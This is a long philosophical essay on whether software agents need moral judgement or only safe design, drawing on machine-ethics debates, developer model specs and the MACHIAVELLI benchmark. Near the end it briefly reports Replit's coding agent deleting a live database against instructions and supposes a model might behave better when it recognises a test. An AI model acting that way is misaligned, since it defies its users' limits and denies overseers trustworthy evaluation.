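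Human oversight often costs less than companies suggest. If a bank handles a million payments a day and a clerk needs two minutes to check one, checking them all would take more than 4,000 clerks working eight hours a day. But if clerks check only the payments the program proposes to stop, say one in a thousand, the work takes about 33 hours a day, or four to five clerks. Similarly, a health insurer could have a doctor read every proposed refusal.

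The review also argues that software operates in a simpler environment than a robot, which would weaken premise 3. Engineers can record every access to a file and label private data, but they cannot easily label everything in a street. The review's example is the Robot Exclusion Protocol, a simple convention that lets website owners tell visiting programs which pages to avoid.

These are good points, but they do not justify drawing the boundary at physical harm. Urgency and physical harm often occur separately. The treatment program can cause a death after days of deliberation, while Knight's router lost money too quickly for anyone to approve its trades. If urgency is what justifies giving a machine moral judgement, the argument should include fast software and exclude slow robots. The review itself treats the power grid as urgent, although the grid is not a robot in the ordinary sense.

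Waiting for a person can also cause harm. Many robots can make themselves safer by stopping, as a train does. But while the treatment program waits for a doctor, the patient goes without her operation, and while the payment program waits for a clerk, the tenant's rent gets later. If the clerks are three days behind, somebody or something has to decide which cases they see first. A program that can tell rent due tomorrow from a magazine subscription will make better use of the clerks' time. Scheutz's list of open questions for engineers begins with how a machine can detect a morally charged situation, and a machine needs that ability even if a person decides what to do.

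Putting urgent cases first is only a modest form of moral judgement, and a few fixed rules might do it well enough. It is much less than Anderson and Anderson or Scheutz have in mind. But it involves weighing harm to the people affected, as premise 4 requires.

The point about simple environments holds for only some software. The exclusion protocol works only if the website's owner has anticipated the problem and the visiting program follows it. The review also appeared long before language-model agents. Even with labels on the files it can open, a program that reads patients' messages has to deal with whatever patients write, including things its designers never considered.

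The defence does show that the argument also needs the premise that no person can make the decision quickly or well enough. This premise would exclude many virtual agents from the argument, including the treatment program if doctors promptly review its refusals. It would also exclude a care robot that can safely wait for a nurse, but not a trading program that must act in milliseconds.

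## The objection that every device would need ethics

An internet-connected fridge can record when its owner opens the door. If a stalker gets the records, he can work out when she is at home, so the fridge can contribute to serious harm. Hardly anyone would conclude that the fridge ought to reason about right and wrong. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use such household devices to argue that the possibility of harm is a poor reason for building AMAs. If they are right, defining harm broadly enough for the argument from automation to cover virtual agents may also defeat the argument.

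### From robots to kettles

They begin with Scheutz's claim that any ordinary decision can become morally charged because somebody might get hurt. They take this to imply that any autonomous robot that interacts with people and could harm them should have moral reasoning. They then ask what "harm" means.

If "harm" means only physical harm, in which van Wynsberghe and Robbins include harm to the mind, the argument ignores the damage that misused data can do. A hacker or a company may obtain personal information from the devices in someone's home. A lender may then refuse that person a mortgage, or a stranger may stalk, blackmail or harass them. If "harm" includes these things, every connected device can cause it, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins list the television, phone, fridge, alarm clock and kettle. Each device would have to be an artificial moral agent (AMA), which they call "simply untenable".

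They raise a similar problem about industrial robots, which would presumably have to become AMAs too. Scheutz would probably accept this. In one of his own examples, a warehouse robot stops abruptly because a worker has come close, and the worker, who was trying to dash past, runs into it.

Scheutz has less reason to accept the conclusion about kettles, because his claim is about machines that make decisions on their own. The objection drops this condition when it moves from robots to fridges. Scheutz mentions a coffeemaker whose coffee can be too hot, and calls it an ethical impact agent, the lowest of Moor's levels. He regards making such machines do more good than harm as a large part of ordinary engineering.

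That answers the objection for kettles, but many household devices make choices. A television may select the next programme for a child, and a thermostat may learn when to turn the heating down. Either could conceivably harm somebody, yet giving the thermostat moral judgement still seems excessive.

### Which premise the absurdity refutes

If several premises together lead to an absurd conclusion, at least one of them is false, but the absurdity does not show which. The two candidates here are that harm includes losing things such as privacy or money, and that any machine that could harm somebody needs moral judgement.

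Narrowing the idea of harm to bodily injury doesn't remove the problem. A kettle can scald a child, so it would still need moral judgement. Formosa and Ryan restate the objection with a toaster that could burn somebody, and the conclusion is just as absurd although no data are involved. If we instead keep the wide idea of harm and give up the claim that any device that can cause harm needs moral judgement, it no longer follows that kettles, toasters or fridges need it. The objection therefore refutes that claim, but not the wide idea of harm.

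The wider idea of harm does make the list of devices longer, since a television seldom injures anyone but can easily leak information. The longer list makes it more obvious that a better premise is needed, but the stalker's victim is still just as badly off.

Moral judgement in the fridge would not help her. If the manufacturer gave every fridge the same password, the stalker can log in and read the records however well the fridge reasons, so she needs a fridge with a better password. A voice assistant in her kitchen would be different. If the stalker asked it when she would be back, it could tell him, refuse, or check with her first. The information and the danger are the same in both cases, but with the assistant the outcome depends on which response it selects.

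### The therapy dog and the emergency call

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also distinguish being in a morally charged situation from having a moral role in it. A therapy dog in a home for elderly people is in such a situation because it could knock over or bite a frail resident. Its trainers make it safe and reliable, but nobody expects it to reason ethically.

They then present a dilemma to those who believe AMAs are inevitable. The belief may be that machines in morally charged situations will inevitably be given moral roles. Corti, the program that listens to emergency calls for signs of a heart attack, seems to be a counterexample, because it gives its findings to a human operator who decides what to do. Or the belief may be only that machines will be in these situations, without moral roles. That would raise little new to discuss, since hospitals already contain microwaves and coffee machines.

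This is a good reply to anyone who thinks that machines must inevitably take over moral decisions. It is less effective against the claim that a machine needs moral judgement if somebody gives it a moral role. In *Responses to a Critique of Artificial Moral Agents* (Poulsen, Byford and colleagues, 2019), the eight contributors answer the critique separately and often disagree with one another. Two of them, Michael and Susan Anderson, explain that they think people will inevitably develop autonomous machines whose actions matter ethically. They would keep people in charge where there is no agreement about the right thing to do. Corti is therefore not a counterexample to their view.

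Adam Poulsen admits that a therapy dog able to understand the residents' values and act on them is an outlandish idea, but he thinks it would be better for them than an ordinary one. He may be right, but that doesn't mean a therapy dog must have this ability. An ordinary therapy dog is acceptable largely because a handler comes with it and takes it away if a resident with dementia is frightened. If the home let the dog wander through the bedrooms at night, the staff could not defend this by saying that nobody had given the dog a moral role.

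An organisation can also hand over a moral role without describing it as one. The health insurer's program in the earlier example decides whether some patients get an operation, which a doctor or claims officer would have recognised as a serious decision. Yet the insurer might say that the program merely processes requests for payment.

### One moral agent for the whole house

Ben Byford, a researcher and technologist who contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, agrees that harm should include indirect harm, which he thinks suits an age of digital banking and social media. But he doesn't think this requires a moral kettle. Most networks of household devices connect to a hub, and engineers could add an AMA there if one were needed. The hub might be a company's central server, a computer in the house, or a set of programs spread over a network.

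A hub would have one advantage over a house full of moral devices. The kettle's records show only when somebody made tea, and the alarm clock's show only when the resident got up. Combined with the television's records, these may reveal that the resident lives alone and leaves at eight every morning. A program at the hub could detect that a request for all three sets of records was dangerous, while each device would receive only a harmless request for its own.

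The suggestion works less well as a general answer. The hub controls only what passes through it, so it can't stop a phone from sending data over the mobile network or a kettle from scalding someone. It also gathers the household's information in one place, where a hacker could steal it more easily. If the hub is a company's server, the owner has to send the company the records she wanted to protect. A fixed rule against sharing records without her permission would prevent much of the harm without any moral judgement by the hub.

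Byford shows that the wide conclusion would be less absurd than it sounds, because forty devices might need only one AMA between them. But his qualification, "if needed", leaves open whether they need one at all.

### Tasks that call for moral agency

Fabio Fossa, another contributor to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, starts from the task instead of the possible harm. If a task requires no moral agency when a person does it, as with boiling water, automating it creates no need for a moral machine. If it does require moral agency, as Fossa thinks driving does, handing it over to an autonomous machine also hands over a moral role, whether or not anyone meant to.

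People who automate such a task can forbid the machine, ignore the moral side of what it does, or build in some sensitivity to it. They could also program the machine to stop whenever a moral question comes up, but Fossa points out that the machine would no longer work autonomously, and fewer people would want it.

On this view, Corti needs no moral judgement because the operators still handle most of the tasks. Fossa thinks Corti would be an AMA if engineers had automated the entire emergency service, including the operators' work. Alejandro Rosas, writing in the same collection, is less sure that more autonomy would make it one. He compares Corti with a cash machine and argues that once it could recognise heart attacks as reliably as a person, it could send ambulances by itself, because the domain is narrow enough for a few rules to cover.

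These views are compatible if they concern different systems. A program that handles only suspected heart attacks could follow a rule such as "send an ambulance if the risk is above 10 per cent". Its designers would make the moral choice when they chose 10 per cent instead of 5 or 50. A program that answered every emergency call would have to deal with more situations than anyone could write rules for, such as a child who won't say what has happened, or a woman who pretends to order a pizza because her attacker is listening.

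Fossa's test has trouble with jobs that require virtues only because people do them. A bank clerk needs honesty, since he might be tempted to keep some of the cash. The cash machine that replaces him has no such temptation and needs only a correct program. Fossa could reply that he expects only some sensitivity to moral constraints, which might be as simple as the limits in a cash machine. But then we cannot use his test to decide when a machine needs judgement of its own.

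It is also hard to apply to tasks that no person has done. A human broker has duties to his customers, but it is not obvious which of those duties apply to a program like Knight Capital's router, which divided orders faster than any person could.

### Some machines but not others

Formosa and Ryan agree with van Wynsberghe and Robbins that a toaster should not be an artificial moral agent (AMA). They accept that not every machine that could harm people should be an AMA, but deny that this means none should. Their main example is a self-driving car about to crash, which has to act before anyone could take over. They also describe three kinds of case in which a safe design is not enough, and add that a machine should make moral judgements only if leaving them to a person would be impossible, too slow, too inefficient or otherwise inappropriate.

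Poulsen and colleagues report that some machine ethicists think all machines should be AMAs, so the objection does address a view that people hold, though none of the eight argues for it themselves. Of the ten recent papers surveyed by Reiter and colleagues, only Formosa and Ryan's openly favours developing AMAs. Two oppose it, and the other seven take neither side.

Sison and Redín object that the need for AMAs always depends on a human decision. A self-driving car has to choose whom to hit only because somebody allowed it on the road, and a legislature could ban it or require a person to be in control. This is true, and it limits what Formosa and Ryan have established. A machine may need moral judgement if people use it in a certain way, but they can choose not to use it that way.

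### Four questions

Together, these replies suggest a threshold. Four questions help to decide whether a system's capacity for harm is a reason to give it moral judgement:

- Does it choose among options?
- Could a bad choice cause serious harm?
- Can its designers specify acceptable choices in advance?
- Can a person make the decision in time?

The case for giving a system moral judgement is good when the system makes choices, the stakes are serious, designers can't specify the choices, and no person has time to decide. If the system doesn't choose, there is nothing for judgement to improve. If the stakes are trivial, moral judgement isn't worth adding. If designers can specify the choices, as Rosas thinks they can for a cash machine, they can make the moral judgements themselves. If a person has time to decide, the system only needs to refer the decision to them, though it may still have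 to recognise which decisions to refer.

| System | Chooses among options? | Serious stakes? | Choices specifiable in advance? | Person can decide in time? | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kettle | Hardly at all | Yes, it can scald | Yes | Usually | No |
| Spam filter | Yes, between a few | Seldom for one message | Not for each message, but limits on errors are possible | Yes, if it keeps what it blocks | No |
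| Trading program | Yes | Yes | Partly, through fixed limits | Not for each trade | Usually not |
| Companion chatbot | Yes, among countless replies | Yes, for some users | No | Not for each reply | Yes |
| Agent with email and payments | Yes | Sometimes | No | Only for actions that it holds for approval | Yes, for serious actions it takes alone |

These answers describe typical versions of each system, and a different design can change them. Suppose a user receives 20 genuine messages a day and her spam filter wrongly blocks one in 1,000, or about seven a year. One of them might be an invitation to a job interview. She can recover it if the filter puts it in a folder that she checks every few days, but not if the filter deletes it at once.

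It is harder to say whether the trading program is above the threshold. Byford names stock-market algorithms, along with drones and self-driving cars, among the systems that are too fast for human decisions. But speed alone does not put a program above the threshold. A fixed limit on how many shares Knight's router could buy in a minute would have contained the losses without the router having to weigh harm. Limits are less helpful if a program's ordinary trades drive down the price of shares that other people have to sell. Its designers might not be able to predict which trades would do this.

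A companion chatbot is above the threshold because its designers can't list everything a lonely or frightened person might write to it. They can write a rule for an explicit mention of suicide, but it is much harder to write one for a user who mentions his friends a little less each week. Employees could review some conversations later, but someone who writes at three in the morning will get a reply before any of them reads his message.

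The agent with access to email and payments shows why the threshold sometimes applies to actions rather than whole systems. Suppose a woman tells such an agent to clear her inbox and pay whatever is due. It finds a plumber's bill for 80 dollars, a message asking her to send her 900-dollar rent to a new account, and a note from her sister, who says she can't cope any more. If the agent must ask before paying anyone more than 100 dollars, the woman gets a chance to notice that the rent request is a fraud. But the limit doesn't stop the agent from filing her sister's note under "no action required", which may do more harm than paying the fraudster. To avoid that mistake, the agent needs some grasp of what matters to people.

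She could require approval for every action, including filing a message. The agent would then be below the threshold, but it would save her very little work. Fossa raises this difficulty about machines that keep stopping.

### Where the threshold is vague

None of the four questions has a sharp boundary. Erica Neely, who also contributed to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues, places machines on a spectrum from toasters to a future artificial intelligence with interests of its own. She thinks present machines are somewhere in the middle, where it is hard to know whether a given machine would have to be an AMA. Choosing among options is a matter of degree. A kettle that learned when its owner gets up would choose a little more than the kettle with a circuit-breaker.

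"Serious" is vague in a different way, because it depends on whether we consider the harm to one person or to everybody. Losing one message is usually trivial. But a filter with 100 million users might lose one important message for each of them every year. If one in 10,000 of those losses led to somebody losing a job, 10,000 people a year would lose their jobs because of the filter. This seems serious, though a better limit on errors might still be a more sensible remedy than moral judgement.

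Designers can always specify something in advance, even if it is only that the system should refuse every request. But a specification is adequate only if it leads to acceptable results, and people will disagree about how many failures they can accept. A rule that handles 99 in 100 emergency calls correctly would still mishandle about 100 calls a day at a service that receives 10,000.

The last question is the easiest to abuse. A bank with five clerks may be able to review every payment its program proposes to stop. If the bank dismisses four clerks, the queue grows until nobody can decide in time, and the program crosses the threshold without any change to its code. Formosa and Ryan allow inefficiency as a reason to leave people out, which invites this problem. It would be better to consider how many clerks the bank could reasonably employ, although "reasonably" is vague too.

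A person may also be present without really deciding anything. Byford quotes a researcher's warning that it "may be overly optimistic" to expect people in self-driving cars to stay alert. Corti's operator is a safeguard if she listens to the caller and sometimes overrules the program, but if she has 20 seconds for each call and always follows the program's recommendation, Corti has in effect taken over her role.

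Van Wynsberghe and Robbins themselves describe a good borderline case. A car with a built-in breathalyser won't start for a woman who has been drinking and is trying to escape a violent partner. The car can only start or not start, and either could lead to someone's death. Its designers can foresee the situation, but a breathalyser measures alcohol and can't detect whether she is in danger. She may not have time to ask anyone for permission.

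Poulsen would never make a breathalyser an AMA, because its purpose is safety and a flexible decision could get somebody killed. Formosa and Ryan reply that a car that can't consider the situation of a drunk woman fleeing danger is hardly better. Both have a point, but a car that could consider her situation would still have to decide whether to believe her, since any drunk driver could claim to be fleeing. An emergency button that started the car at low speed and called the police would let her leave without requiring the car to judge her story. The car is probably below the threshold with the button and above it without, even though the danger to her is the same.

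## Safe design or moral judgement for agents without bodies

An emergency button in a car can help a drunk woman escape a violent partner without the car having to judge her story. The button is a safety feature, and van Wynsberghe and Robbins think safety features are the right way to deal with dangerous machines in general. On their view, a virtual agent needs a better design or a more restricted job rather than moral judgement, even when it makes serious choices that nobody can specify in advance or take over in time.

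### Guards, sensors and a Go board

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins point out that people have always dealt with dangerous devices by adding safety features or restricting where the devices are used. Lifts have sensors that stop the doors from closing on somebody, lawn mowers have guards over their blades, and people don't use chainsaws in nurseries. According to Van Wynsberghe and Robbins, machine ethicists are the first to propose moral reasoning as the solution to a safety problem.

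Guarding against harm and restricting where an agent can operate both work for software. A spending limit on a payment agent is a kind of guard, and read-only access to records restricts where an agent can operate.

Van Wynsberghe and Robbins use AlphaGo to respond to the premise that designers cannot foresee every choice a machine will make. AlphaGo's designers may not know its next move, but it can only make moves in a game of Go, so its unpredictability hurts nobody. An unpredictable system is dangerous only if it can also do damage, and engineers can remove that ability instead of trying to improve the system's choices.

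Three contributors to the reply by Poulsen and colleagues doubt that the AlphaGo example generalizes very far. Neely thinks a truly autonomous machine would need a flexibility that AlphaGo does not. Rosas agrees that AlphaGo needs no ethics, but only because its knowledge is limited to Go. An agent that could learn facts of every kind would also learn how people get hurt, and he thinks it unwise to build one without also giving it the knowledge that harms are bad. Byford expects commercial pressure to lead companies to use programs like AlphaGo outside the game. This is a prediction about companies, so it could equally be a reason to regulate them.

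Van Wynsberghe and Robbins also object to the word "moral", because it invites users to believe that a machine cares about them. Winfield replies that when a passer-by stops a child who is looking at her phone from walking into a hole in the pavement, the act is moral as well as safe. A harm-based argument depends on whether a program that weighs harm would hurt fewer people than one with only guards and limits, not on which word we use.

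### Envelopment

In *AI and the path to envelopment*, Robbins (2019) develops restriction into a general condition for using AI. In robotics, an envelope is the three-dimensional space a robot can reach. Floridi's example of a successful envelope is the dishwasher. A humanoid robot at a sink might scrub a nonstick pan with an abrasive brush or mistake a tablet computer for a plate. A dishwasher needs hardly any intelligence because its makers have built a closed box around the task.

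Floridi uses envelopes to explain when machines succeed, while Robbins uses them to explain when machines are acceptable. Robbins thinks people may use a program whose reasoning nobody understands if they know its training data, inputs, function, outputs and boundaries. For example, people may not understand how a program detects skin cancer, but they know that its input is a photograph of a mole and its output is one of two labels.

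Robbins's theory applies unchanged to virtual agents, because he allows for virtual envelopes as well as physical ones and counts invasions of privacy, financial harm and restrictions on autonomy as harms. He argues that when a system's possible inputs are unlimited, its outputs must be harmless whatever the input. In his example, AlphaGo would still only produce legal Go moves even if somebody fed it live video from security cameras all over the world.

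Few useful programs meet that standard. The clinic's diary program may have only three outputs (add, move or cancel an entry), but the entry it cancels might be a dialysis session. Robbins recognises that having few outputs is not enough. A loan program can only approve or refuse, yet he thinks an opaque algorithm should not make the decision, because a rejected applicant deserves an explanation. He also admits that envelopment does not settle which jobs people should give to machines, so somebody still has to make that moral judgement.

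Robbins's analysis of Corti shows that an envelope may also have to include the people who use the program. Corti's worst mistake is to miss a heart attack, and he thinks the consequences are the same as if the emergency service did not have the program. That is true only if the operator would have done the same without it. If she has come to rely on Corti and sends no ambulance because it raised no alarm, the caller is worse off than he would have been without the program.

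Digital assistants are harder to envelop. In 2018, an Amazon Echo recorded a couple's private conversation and sent it to one of the husband's employees. Amazon said the device had misheard parts of the conversation as a series of commands. Robbins objects that owners do not know which sounds will activate the device, or everything it can do in response. He concludes that using a machine is unethical if its envelope is too difficult to build. He applies this to driverless cars, and says his conditions would also exclude general-purpose AI, which he did not then consider a realistic prospect.

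On this view, many of today's language-model agents should not be on sale, because they accept almost any text and people can connect them to almost any account. The position is consistent, but it gives little guidance about agents that people already use without an adequate envelope.

Robbins discusses a robot that decides the order in which patients receive treatment, as do Formosa and Ryan. Robbins thinks the risk is unacceptable because there are too many possible situations for anyone to work out how the robot might hurt people. Formosa and Ryan think the robot needs moral judgement because it has to weigh one patient's safety against another's. Robbins concedes that it might do less harm than the people who now do the job, but he thinks this is nearly impossible to test, especially before anyone uses the robot. His objection would be weaker for a program that ranks written requests,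 because a hospital could run it for a year without acting on its rankings and compare them with the doctors' decisions.

### When a safe program is not enough

Formosa and Ryan call the choice between safety and moral agency a false dichotomy. They describe three kinds of case in which a safe machine may not be enough, and all three can arise with software.

In the first case, the machine allows harm by doing nothing. Safe design keeps a robot from pushing anyone into a river, but does not make it rescue someone who is drowning. Suppose a man tells a chatbot that he is going to his former girlfriend's house tonight to make her sorry. The chatbot has not harmed her, but if it tells no one, she may be badly hurt. If it reports him, the police may arrive at the home of someone who was only venting his anger.

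A fixed rule works badly here, because never disclosing a conversation would leave the woman unprotected, while reporting every threat would breach the confidence of many people who are no danger to anyone. Suppose a service has 10 million conversations a day, and 100 of them reveal a real plan to hurt somebody. A detector that catches 90 of the 100 and wrongly flags one in 1,000 of the others would produce about 10,000 false reports a day, and fewer than one report in 100 would be correct.

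The chatbot could reduce mistakes by asking the man what he means, trying to calm him down, and considering what else he has written. But it doesn't have to make the final decision. If a reviewer needs three minutes for each flagged conversation, about 60 people working eight hours a day could read them all, which a large company could afford. Formosa and Ryan would accept this, since they would leave moral judgements to a person wherever practical. The chatbot still needs enough judgement to decide what to write while the man waits, and perhaps which conversations the reviewers should see first.

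In the second kind of case, the machine must weigh one person's safety against another's. Suppose a wife tries to move all $20,000 out of a joint account at midnight. If she is robbing her husband, the bank's program can protect him by freezing the account. If she is escaping from him, the freeze may leave her without money for a hotel. The program cannot protect both of them by being more careful, because protecting one puts the other at risk.

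Formosa and Ryan argue that making machines more capable makes moral dilemmas rarer but does not eliminate them. They are responding to critics of machine ethics, who sometimes claim that a more capable machine would not face such dilemmas. Formosa and Ryan discuss experiments by Winfield in which a virtual guard robot tried to keep avatars from falling into a hole but could not save them all. Miller and colleagues argued that this problem would be solved by making the robot more capable, not "more ethical".

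The bank could also let either spouse withdraw half the money immediately and hold the rest until a clerk has telephoned them both. This would give the wife enough for a hotel and limit the husband's loss, without the program having to guess who is telling the truth. Someone must still weigh the two customers' interests, but the bank's staff do so in advance, when they write the rule. Formosa and Ryan are right that safety alone cannot settle such a case, but that does not mean the program must make the moral judgement itself.

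Finally, safety can conflict with another value. Formosa and Ryan describe a patient who chooses not to take her medicine. A robot designed only for safety might try to make sure she always takes it, which ignores her autonomy. They think the robot needs to weigh her safety against her autonomy, as the Andersons' system EthEl does. Fossa imagines a patient of sound mind who has decided to stop eating, and a robot that keeps feeding her without hurting her. The robot is safe, but many people would still think it was acting wrongly.

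A program could face the same conflict without touching the patient. Suppose an app reminds a woman to take her heart pills and can tell her daughter when she misses one. Telling the daughter every time is the safest policy, but the woman may not want her daughter to know. The app could ask her once and follow her answer. But if she later becomes confused and starts forgetting doses, that answer may no longer reflect what she wants. If she had said no, an app that can only follow that setting will not tell her daughter, even when the missed doses make her ill.

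### Safety first, judgement second

Poulsen proposes a way to combine the two approaches. His example is an autonomous wheelchair that stops when its sensors detect something close. The wheelchair lets an impatient user take over the steering and drive faster, because it gives weight to the user's independence. If the user is about to hit somebody, it locks him out of the controls and drives itself again. The wheelchair makes moral choices only in situations its designers chose beforehand, and safety always takes priority.

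A payment agent that must ask before spending more than 100 dollars could work in much the same way. Within that limit, it can decide that an overdue electricity bill matters more than a magazine subscription. Combining the limit with the agent's judgement seems better than relying on either alone, because the limit restricts the damage if the judgement is poor, and the agent can handle cases that the limit does not cover.

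The arrangement depends on having a safe state. A wheelchair can usually stop, but a chatbot that stops answering leaves a frightened user alone. Poulsen and a colleague tested his approach in a study with 102 participants and found that a care robot designed to respect individual users' values was acceptable and usable. This is evidence that people like the idea, but not that it prevents harm, and it doesn't address agents that lack a safe state.

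Winfield, who has built some of these machines, is more cautious. He regards artificial moral agents as a scientific project to find out whether a computer can model moral behaviour, and doubts that using them in the real world is wise. In 2019, he wrote that the only explicit ethical agents were a handful of laboratory prototypes with limited functions. If they ever became practical, he would want public consultation first, then tougher testing standards and more regulatory oversight than ordinary robots receive.

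He also rejects the idea that unpredictability is a special reason for building them, since every robot behaves more or less unpredictably among people. He wants a care robot to answer questions such as "what would you do if I fell down?" If it then behaves as its owner expects, she may come to trust it, though he doubts that its ethics would have much to do with her trust. Software could do the same. A payment agent that told its owner which bills it would pay next week would give her a chance to correct it, whether or not it had any moral judgement.

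### What changes without a body

Some limits are much easier to impose on software than on a robot. Keeping a car away from pedestrians requires rebuilding the street, but a company can keep an agent from spending more than 100 dollars by setting a limit in a system that the agent does not control. This costs the company almost nothing, and it can apply the limit to every copy of the agent on the same day.

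Many of an agent's actions are also reversible, or can be made so with a little preparation. A bank can hold a large payment for an hour, an email service can delay a message for a minute, and a company can keep yesterday's copy of its records. Leaked information is an exception, and people can undo a mistake only if somebody notices it.

Scale makes software more dangerous. Suppose a housing adviser wrongly believes that tenants may withhold rent until their landlord refunds a late fee. She might mislead 20 tenants in a month. If a chatbot with 50 million users makes the same mistake, and one user in 10,000 asks about it that month, it misleads 5,000 people. Limiting what the chatbot can do to each user would not reveal the pattern. The company would have to look at all the conversations together. Once it found the mistake, however, it could correct it for every user at once, whereas 250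 housing advisers would have to be corrected separately.

Speech is the hardest thing to contain. AlphaGo is safe because every legal move in Go is harmless, but there is no similar set of harmless sentences. "You can stop taking the tablets now" is good advice for a patient who has finished a course of antibiotics but dangerous for someone with epilepsy. A filter applied only to the sentence cannot distinguish these cases, because the danger depends on who reads it.

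A company can limit a chatbot to answers that its staff have written and checked, as Air Canada could have done with its refund policy. But people value general chatbots for responding to what the user has just written, and a list of approved answers would remove most of that value. Designers can therefore reasonably rely mainly on limits to control what an agent does to accounts and records, and rely more on its judgement in conversation and in choices that the limits allow.

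### What developers tell their models

Two large developers have published long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic released *Claude’s Constitution* in January 2026 and uses it in training its model Claude. *Claude’s Constitution* covers psychological, financial and societal harms as well as physical ones, whether they fall on users, other people, non-human beings or society.

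It also treats direct harms as generally worse than harms that occur through another person's free action, and holds unrequested actions to a higher standard than requested ones. A locksmith who breaks into a house is more culpable than one who teaches a lockpicking class to a future burglar. A financial adviser who moves a client's money into bad investments unasked is more culpable than one who does it on the client's instructions. Anthropic adds that all four may have acted wrongly.

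This is compatible with an indirect harm being no smaller for its victim, because culpability and the size of a loss are separate considerations in the constitution. Claude is supposed to consider how likely a harm is, how severe and reversible it is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, whether they consented, whether Claude's help makes any difference, and whether Claude is the immediate cause. A fraud that Claude only assists could therefore count for more than a small loss that it causes itself.

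Anthropic asks Claude to imagine 1,000 different users sending the same message. Most people who ask which household chemicals are dangerous to mix are probably curious or careful, so Claude should tell them what not to combine. For some requests, it should refuse even if only one user in a million would misuse the answer. This approach suits a program that talks to millions of people, because the way it answers a question is more like a policy than a single decision.

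The constitution mostly favours judgement over rules, because rules cannot cover every situation. Anthropic also worries that if Claude always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, it might learn the broader lesson that protecting itself matters more than the person it is talking to. But the document keeps some absolute prohibitions, such as never helping with a biological weapons attack. It also puts support for human oversight ahead of Claude's wider ethics, because training may have left the model with mistaken values. This resembles Poulsen's ordering, although the safety that comes first is people's ability to correct the model, not the physical safety of a user.

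An unhelpful answer is never automatically the safe choice, since it may leave someone without information they need. Semafor's *Anthropic vows to protect humanity with AI ‘constitution’* (2026) compares Anthropic's constitution to Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which were nearly impossible to program in the traditional way because "harm" is ill-defined. A language model can at least work with the word's ordinary, vague meaning.

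OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the announcement of a revision on 29 October 2026, says that models need to exercise good judgement in situations their instructions do not explicitly address. Harm minimisation is one of the revised document's five values. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes it as respecting firm safety boundaries and accounting for the foreseeable consequences of the model's actions. This description combines limits with judgement and does not restrict the consequences to bodily injury.

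OpenAI also addresses both causing harm and helping with it. *Our approach to the Model Spec* lists preventing models from "causing serious harm to users or others" among the Model Spec's goals. One red line in the October 2025 edition, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), is that nobody should ever use the models to facilitate critical and high-severity harms, such as acts of violence. The latest revision also gives more attention to agents. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that controlling and communicating side effects is now a user-level principle, with clearer guidance on what the model has authority to do. For example, an agent tidying a folder might delete a file as a side effect.

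The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers the new version of OpenAI's Model Spec similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026), is that in many of the added examples several considerations already support the same answer, so the examples teach the model little about difficult cases. This is a serious weakness if the purpose is to develop judgement, because a model needs guidance most when considerations conflict, as they do for the chatbot that encounters a threat.

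Neither company relies on judgement alone. Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance* describes a usage policy for Anthropic's customers that takes effect on 12 November 2026. When Claude contributes to decisions about people's health, finances, legal rights or livelihoods, a qualified person must oversee those decisions, and the customer must tell the people affected that it used AI. The policy adds physical safeguards for dangerous machines that operate by themselves. Customers must be able to monitor and stop them, and the machines must remain safe if Claude disconnects.

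### Whether moral instruction works

Writing down how a model should behave does not guarantee that it will behave that way. Anthropic warns that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reports that OpenAI's current models do not yet fully reflect the revised Spec. Many people recognise the need for something better. In 2025, Iason Gabriel and colleagues called in *Nature* for a new ethics for AI agents.

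Researchers have tested moral instruction in text games. The MACHIAVELLI benchmark, which Alexander Pan and colleagues released in 2023, consists of 134 choose-your-own-adventure stories in which an agent picks what its character does next. It scores the agent on its success in the story and on behaviour such as deceiving or injuring other characters. Pan and colleagues found some tension between succeeding and avoiding such behaviour, but could steer language-model agents towards less harmful choices while the agents still played competently.

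The result supports the claim that moral guidance can change what a program without a body chooses to do. But the victims were fictional, and the models were much weaker than those of 2026. A newer model might follow moral guidance more reliably, or it might recognise a test and behave better than it would with a real account. The benchmark also compares agents only with and without guidance, so it does not measure how much guidance adds to good limits, which van Wynsberghe and Robbins would want to know.

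Researchers could compare limits with moral instruction by giving the same 10,000 tasks to four versions of an agent. Suppose the version with neither makes 200 harmful choices, the one with only instruction makes 80, the one with only limits makes 50, and the one with both makes 30. Instruction then prevents 120 harmful choices on its own, but only 20 when added to the limits. Those 20 could still be the most serious, for instance if they were all cruel or misleading messages that no spending limit would catch. The researchers would also have to count the useful tasks that each version refused or failed to finish, because an agent can avoid harmful choices by doing nothing.

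The two methods also fail in different ways. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite an instruction to change nothing. If an agent follows an instruction 999 times in 1,000, it will ignore it about 1,000 times in a million payments. A properly enforced limit of 100 dollars per payment would block every larger payment, but it would allow a payment of 90 dollars to a swindler.
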